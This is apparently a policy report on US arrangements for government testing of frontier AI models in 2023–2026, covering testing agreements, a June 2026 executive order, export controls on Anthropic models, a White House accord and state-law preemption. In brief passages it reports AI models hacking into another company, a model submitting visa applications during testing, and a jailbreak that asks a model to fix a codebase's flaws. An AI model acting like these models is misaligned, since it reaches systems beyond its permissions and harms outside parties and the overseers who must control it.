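| Testing framework, August 2026 | Unknown | Expected to follow the order | Unknown | No | Unknown |
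| September accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None reported | None reported | Yes | Neither in press accounts |

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and no company appears to face a legal penalty for leaving one. The testing agreements are the hardest to judge, because the government has announced them without setting out their full terms.

### The 2023 White House commitments

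The Biden administration announced the first agreement on July 21, 2023, a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had signed too.

Each company made eight promises. It would have its own staff and outside experts test its models before release for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would share information about dangers with governments and other companies, guard unreleased weights against theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. It would develop ways to label AI-generated content and publish reports on what its models can and cannot do. The last two promises were to study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build systems that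 help with problems like cancer and climate change.

The commitments did not give officials access to any model. Companies could choose their own outside testers, and O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that the commitments left open who would do the audits and hold the companies accountable.

The companies received no legal relief either, and the commitments did not cover copyright or state law. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation on the same subjects took effect. According to the entry *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. OpenAI's 2025 proposal instead offered voluntary cooperation as a substitute for regulation by the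 states.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the commitments by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

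Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, one of the promises that mattered most for national security. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

The scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to conduct. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero, and companies have decent reasons to keep security measures private. But outsiders cannot tell that company from one that did nothing. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way others can verify.

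OpenAI's exchange would have the same problem. If Congress gave up state regulation in return for voluntary cooperation, somebody would have to check that companies were cooperating. Testing agreements are easier to check than the 2023 promises, because a federal office at least knows whether it has received a model.

### The testing agreements of August 2024

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within four months.

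In 2023, companies had promised only to arrange testing themselves, but under these agreements a federal office would do some of it. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which normally create no duty that a court would enforce, so a company could probably have skipped a test without breaking any law.

The announcement did not mention copyright, liability or state legislation. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed a month later. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but signed the testing agreement without any federal promise of protection from the bill.

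### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

The Trump administration kept the testing program. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements between CAISI and three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI Action Plan.

NIST did not explain which terms had changed, but the stated purpose is different. The 2024 announcement was about safety research and testing. In 2026 NIST emphasized national security, voluntary product improvements, and helping the government understand how the United States compares with other countries in AI. A company could reasonably expect less pressure over social harms such as bias, and more interest in how its model could help an attacker or a rival state.

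CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not break them down by company or stage, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place early enough to affect a release. The following month, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the June 2026 order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

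Companies gained one administrative benefit that OpenAI had sought in 2025. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. Developers therefore don't have to arrange separate tests with several agencies, although those agencies can still request them.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The change was smaller for the companies. Google had recommended in 2025 that the Commerce Department lead voluntary evaluations, and Anthropic had wanted testing anyway. Of the three new signatories, xAI had the most immediate dispute over a training-data rule. It was suing California over AB 2013, the disclosure law, but NIST's announcement did not mention the dispute.

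### The June 2026 order

The next step was an executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2. He had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. BGR called the signed order a scaled-back version of that draft.

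The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, while an earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90. Yet Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. Both could be right, because changing 90 to 30 would barely alter the text even though it cuts the time by two thirds.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how good a model is at cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

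The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would use the model early, mainly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

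The order's 30 days of government access come before the developer plans to release a covered model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. The model would go first to the government, then to selected organizations such as banks or utilities, and only later to everyone else. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer might wait much longer than 30 days to sell its model widely. Evaluators might also get more time before the public has the model, if their access continues.

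Thirty days is also a maximum with no minimum, so a company that handed over a model for two days would still fit the description. The order leaves it to the framework to settle whether that would satisfy officials.

The order is much narrower than CAISI's own agreements because it covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall below the threshold, though CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements. CAISI, which OpenAI had built its 2025 offer around, has a secondary role under the order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role.

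### What the order gives companies

The main benefit to developers is protection for what they hand over. Government access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and to rules on use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that an employee or contractor steals or leaks the model, whose weights may be worth billions of dollars.

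"Intellectual property" here means the developer's own, such as its weights and technical secrets, not the books and articles in the training data. The order has no provisions on fair use or dataset disclosure.

OpenAI had also asked in October 2025 for a specific exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. The president cannot create one by executive order because the exemptions are set by statute. An existing exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information would probably cover much of what companies share, but the companies would have to rely on officials and judges to apply it.

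Developers also get a written assurance that the section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This has some value for companies that feared a licensing system, but it limits only the powers that the section creates. The federal government keeps its other powers, including export controls, which it used on two Anthropic models that same month.

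A company would also struggle to enforce any of these assurances. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the United States, so if an agency mishandled a model, the developer would need to find another law to sue under.

The order could indirectly help developers win customers. It directs agencies to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Companies that join would be doing useful work for the government as well as giving it access to their models.

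One provision of the executive order could increase developers' legal exposure. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. In response, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, advised developers to check that their own systems cannot gain unauthorized access to anything. It was published before OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, so prosecutors would find it hard to charge a developer over an accident during testing, but the order gives developers no immunity.

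Levi and colleagues also see continuity with the 2023 commitments. They expect no penalty for a developer that stays out, though it may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Those contracts and early access are the closest the order comes to a reward for taking part, and the text does not guarantee either.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still welcomed the order, each calling it an important step. Lehane, who had signed OpenAI's 2025 offer, said safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". In that report, OpenAI expressed no disappointment at being offered a testing system without preemption.

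### What is known of the testing framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. A White House official said on August 3 that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Company staff reviewed the text at the White House the next day. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies present and reported that it was unclear whether the text was final.

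The public has not seen the White House framework for testing AI models. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

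Outsiders know about the framework mostly from the June order and leaks. Axios expected it to set the rules for the 30 days of access, including confidentiality, security and nondisclosure. Outsiders don't know which organizations can become trusted partners, whether a foreign government such as Britain's could be one, or which companies have joined. Attending a meeting is some evidence of interest, but a company could still read the terms and decline.

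In the clearest leak, three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would not apply to open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The review would concentrate on the most capable closed products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is an argument for exempting open models, since they were less capable than the best closed ones and a small developer that gives its model away may not be able to afford a month's delay. But the exemption is odd on safety grounds. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards after release or withdraw the product, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. CAISI can download and test open models after release,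 as it did with GLM-5.2, but that is too late to prevent the release.

The exemption also affects which companies have something to trade, because a company that publishes its weights would not have to give the government early access under this framework. If Congress later rewarded participation with relief from state law, it would have to decide whether and how developers of open models could qualify.

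高 (2026) described a similar limit to closed models, at least for now, in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. 高 also reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of AI oversight. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick. That complicates the May 2026 arrangement, under which CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact.

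Because the framework is secret, it could contain promises to companies. It cannot grant preemption, because no agency has that power. It could include a promise to support a bill or to give participants an advantage in contracting, but no published account mentions such a promise.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

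Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman) and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Elon Musk). The signatories only partly overlap with CAISI's testing partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but NIST did not name either as a testing partner in May.

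According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place and to work with an independent external auditor, who would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would then consider reports from internal and external auditors. Some companies were already taking some of these steps.

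These measures differ from early access because the examiners would be the company's own staff, its directors and an auditor it had hired. Press accounts do not mention any government right to use the models or see the auditor's findings. Publicly traded companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and a regulator inspects the auditors. No one has reported similar standards or inspections under the accord.

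The accord has no legal force; the president called it "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei said that discussions about how to address the risks were continuing.

Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should trust companies so much to police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His position is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's offer, in which companies would cooperate in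 exchange for less liability.

Reports of the accord do not mention the companies receiving anything for signing it. At an event earlier that day, however, the president promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He did not make this a condition of the accord, and a later president or Congress could ignore it. He also said the executives had agreed to address local opposition to data centers by giving more money to schools or trying to reduce energy costs. This was another offer from the companies, and it also had no connection to training data.

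### Deadlines for auditors and controls

The administration then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. It began by telling companies to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

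The accord's commitments had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force and representatives of the six companies met and agreed on the following dates.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
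| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to catch models that reach computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They respond directly to the summer's hacking incidents.

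The dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but still called it nonbinding.

The timetable has weak points. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They are due to be hired a month before the standards are due, so some may start work before they have anything to audit against. The directors are supposed to review compliance a month after the company hires its auditor, which is probably too early for a completed audit, and the companies will only "aim" to hold that board meeting.

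### OpenAI's offer and the record

OpenAI's March 2025 submission listed what the government should provide to companies that gave it access. Several items on that list now exist in some form.

| What OpenAI proposed in March 2025 | What companies had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure federal sites for testing | CAISI's agreements allow classified testing |
| Tools and classified threat intelligence | Agencies may share classified cyber assessments with developers |
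| "Glide paths" to government contracts | Possible advantages for participants, but no promise |
| Confidentiality for company information | Protection under the June 2026 order, but no new exemption from public records law |
| Liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security | Nothing in the published terms |

Companies have received what the executive branch can supply by itself, and most of it helps the government test models properly. They have not received the legal relief, which was the biggest concession.

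No company received preemption of state laws in any of these agreements. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft House bill, one of several proposals in Congress. OpenAI was still campaigning for a uniform federal law in August. By then, according to 高, Lehane wanted California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar safety laws first, and Congress to then adopt the result as the national rule. That strategy depends on state legislatures at least as much as on what OpenAI does for CAISI.

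Some developers do not want preemption on those terms. Anthropic, one of the government's first two testing partners, supported mandatory testing but opposed a federal law that would cancel existing state safety laws unless Congress replaced them with something at least as strong. Preemption alone would therefore give Anthropic little reason to provide access, which it was already providing.

The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws by other means. In a December 2025 order, it directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and raised the possibility of using federal funds to pressure states. Any relief would apply to every developer a state law covers, including one that refused all government testing, so it gives developers no reason to cooperate.

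The published terms also include no liability protection. They neither limit lawsuits by people harmed by a model nor provide the narrower immunity for testing safeguards that OpenAI requested in October 2025.

Anthropic's experience is the clearest test of whether early model access protects a company from copyright claims. Its testing agreement gave the government early access to Claude from 2024, but this was no defense in the Bartz copyright case, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

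The Justice Department's brief for OpenAI came three months after the June order, which would fit a hidden exchange. But the department's argument would help Meta as much as OpenAI, whether or not Meta let anyone test its models.

OpenAI's offer has therefore become less persuasive. Officials have obtained early-access agreements from five developers without giving any of them relief from state law, so they have less reason to ask Congress for preemption in exchange for access. Preemption could still secure things that the present agreements lack, such as a guaranteed length of access, published results, or the participation of companies that have stayed out, but OpenAI proposed none of these in 2025.

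## How voluntary is the access?

No published rule requires an American AI company to give the government early access to a model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that companies now knew what the department could do if they stayed out of the voluntary process.

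### The June 12 directive

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ten days after President Trump signed the June 2026 order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, or the related Mythos 5 without a license. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

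Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had to work out the reason from conversations with officials. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

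Anthropic lost its product even though it had let the government test the model. In the weeks before the launch, it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. American officials reportedly raised no objection when the company announced its release plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The case is therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat a company that declined testing.

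Some observers suspected a grudge, because in February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted the speculation and said Commerce could end it by publishing its reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported another possible trigger, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House.

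Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), faced questions about this on July 14, when he presented his budget request, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny the Jassy report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

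The letter cited two legal provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both. The first is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and identified no military intelligence use. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better but still requires an export.

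It is far from clear that using a chatbot involves a deemed export. Under the export rules, a company makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is treated as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

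The department's best answer is probably distillation, in which a foreign developer could train its own model on Fable's answers. Access might therefore eventually give away much of the technology, and Anthropic has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If object code isn't treated as a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should be treated as one because of distillation.

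In 2024 Representative Michael McCaul said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. McCaul was promoting a bill to grant that authority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 3, but it did not become law in that Congress.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause from Anthropic before ordering one. Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

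A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, which may leave the court little to decide. The department's legal theory is therefore doubtful but largely untested, and officials could use it again.

### How the suspension ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. In late June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press reported. DW described the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

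On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In a letter seen by Reuters, he said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic had publicly objected to the directive but did not wait for a court to rule on it. A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to settle quickly, even if it expects to win a lawsuit a year later.

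### Customer approvals for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. The Decoder reported that the White House science office and the national cyber director's office then pressed for a staggered release. OpenAI drew up a plan and shared it with senior officials, but Lutnick called Altman to warn him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

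In a memo obtained by The Information, Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

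OpenAI put this more gently in its public announcement, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead (*Scoop*, 2026). The public release followed on July 9. That day, according to Fortune (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials and described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

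No published order or regulation required early model access. The June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework, but agencies had not finished writing it.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After release | Before general release |
| Legal instrument | "Is informed" letter under export law | None published; a request |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
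| Access in the meantime | Nobody at first, then approved organizations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| How it ended | Commerce withdrew the controls after Anthropic accepted conditions | General release after more tests and changes |

OpenAI could in principle have refused. But it received the request less than two weeks after the government had taken its main rival's best models off the market, and OpenAI could not know whether it would get a similar letter.

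### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though he concedes that no single step creates one. The administration sets the standards that models must meet, decides who may use them early and influences when companies can release them, all without explicit authority from Congress. Conner sees an implicit threat behind the government's requests. Once it had used export controls on Anthropic, every other developer had to take those requests seriously.

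Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He worries more about favoritism. A president could secretly approve one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that nobody outside the process could tell if it had.

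The administration denies that companies need government permission to release their models. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them. The official said the June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing.

The order's assurance covers only the section on frontier models, and the White House text leaves agencies' existing powers, including export control, intact. Lutnick's letter was therefore consistent with the order, and a company that fears another letter can't take reassurance from the order.

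At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they did not follow the path set out in the order. By describing a penalty for staying out of the program, Kessler largely gave up the claim that it is voluntary.

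Even so, "licensing" overstates what the record shows. A licensing system covers every company in its scope, whereas these were two cases in one month, both before the testing framework existed. Conner also writes of companies being punished for not complying with requests, but public accounts do not show that Anthropic had refused one before June 12. The government has shown that it can stop a release without warning and without publishing its reasons. That may be worse for a developer than a license, because a license applicant at least knows what to file and when to expect an answer.

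By October officials were openly describing some cooperation as mandatory. Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force as saying that companies must report and correct such incidents and that this "is not optional". The leaders referred to the memorandum the government had secured from the leading companies, apparently the nonbinding September accord, but did not specify a penalty.

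### Who has read the rules

The testing framework that agencies finished in August could have made the process more predictable, but the White House has not published it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). A White House official said the administration was consulting "many more" companies than those three.

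Smaller developers say they were left out. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's report that the White House generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the conversations. According to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, they mainly fear losing customers. The framework appears to exempt open models from review, which may push customers toward closed models that seem to have government approval. Some of these developers do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

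Even a company that has read the framework could be unsure whether its next model is covered. Press reports suggest that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term.

On September 9, 28 organizations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy nonprofit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which also included the Center for American Progress, Public Citizen, the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. These groups seldom agree on regulation. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its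 own oversight. They also pointed out that Congress is trying to write AI law without having seen the administration's rules.

Security concerns may justify withholding some of the text. The June 2026 order requires a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities, because the tests could reveal which attacks the government worries about most. A published threshold might also help a developer keep a model just below it. The coalition accepted that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. But these reasons apply to the tests and perhaps the threshold, and don't explain why the public can't know who decides, how long a review takes, how a company becomes a trusted partner, or whether a developer can appeal. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process.

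Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, had asked for much of this in early August, including the standards for deciding whether a model is a security risk and the recourse companies have. They warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns will turn to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price matters more to those customers, though he agreed that unpredictable policy makes the problem worse.

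### CAISI's independence

Companies that hand over a model also have to trust the people testing it, and CAISI has had an unstable year. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST, its parent agency, is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

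Control has also been moving toward the White House. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. Their offices had pressed OpenAI to stagger its release.

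The Associated Press reported in November, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders are now less likely to notice interference because CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

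The administration has also reportedly asked companies to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. Google made a similar proposal in 2025, that each developer work mainly with its own government. British and American testers both tested Fable before its launch. If American agencies now take the full 30 days first, UK AISI may get little or no time before release, and the public would lose a second opinion from testers who do not answer to the White House.

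CAISI may also have a role in enforcement. When House members asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable, he said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, CAISI. The office that invites companies to share their models voluntarily may therefore supply the evidence for taking those models off the market. This gives a developer that finds a worrying flaw some reason to hesitate before telling CAISI.

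### What compulsion does to the bargain

The value of OpenAI's 2025 offer of access depends on what the government could get without it. Suppose full cooperation is worth 100 to the government, and the threat of another export-control letter already secures 80. The offer would then add only 20, and preempting state law is a large concession for Congress to make in return.

Some of the cooperation remains voluntary even under the threat of export controls. Export law lets the Commerce Department stop a company from serving foreigners, but it does not clearly let the department order a company to hand over an unreleased model, supply a version without safeguards or send its engineers to Washington. Testers learn the most from this kind of help, and a reluctant company can easily provide less of it. The threat is also legally fragile, because a court could rule that access to a chatbot is not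 an export. Such a ruling would weaken the threat and make voluntary cooperation more valuable again.

Secrecy causes problems for both sides of an exchange. If Congress preempted state safety laws for companies that follow the testing framework, legislators would be rewarding compliance with rules they might not have read, and states would lose their own laws without being able to check what replaced them. A company that believed an agency had broken the terms could not easily prove it in public, and the June 2026 order gives it no right to sue.

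The events of 2026 may also have changed what companies want most. OpenAI's 2025 submission complained about 781 state bills, but the most burdensome interventions of the following summer came from the federal government. During its restricted launch, OpenAI said it wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear and fair process set out in statute. Preempting state law would not create either process.

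## How would Congress write the exchange into law?

During 2026, members of Congress drafted or outlined several bills that would grant some of the legal relief OpenAI asked for in 2025. Most would impose safety duties on every large developer and separately override some state law for everyone, rather than set up a voluntary exchange. Only one, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, is known to remove a training-data rule.

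### Choices in drafting

Congress could make the relief conditional on cooperation with federal testers, as OpenAI proposed in 2025. Or it could make the relief automatic by barring states from enforcing certain AI rules against anyone, and put the developers' duties in other sections of the same law.

Conditional relief gives a company a lasting reason to cooperate, because the company loses the protection if it stops. But a federal office has to certify who is cooperating, and a state official has to check that office's list before enforcing state law. Automatic relief is simpler, and companies can rely on it. But they keep it however badly they behave, so the law needs penalties strong enough to replace the threat of losing it.

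The statute's wording determines which state laws it preempts, as the broad and narrow versions of OpenAI's request showed. A time limit makes the relief worth less to companies but forces Congress to revisit the subject. Congress must also choose who judges compliance. Government testers need staff and money, private auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and courts are slow.

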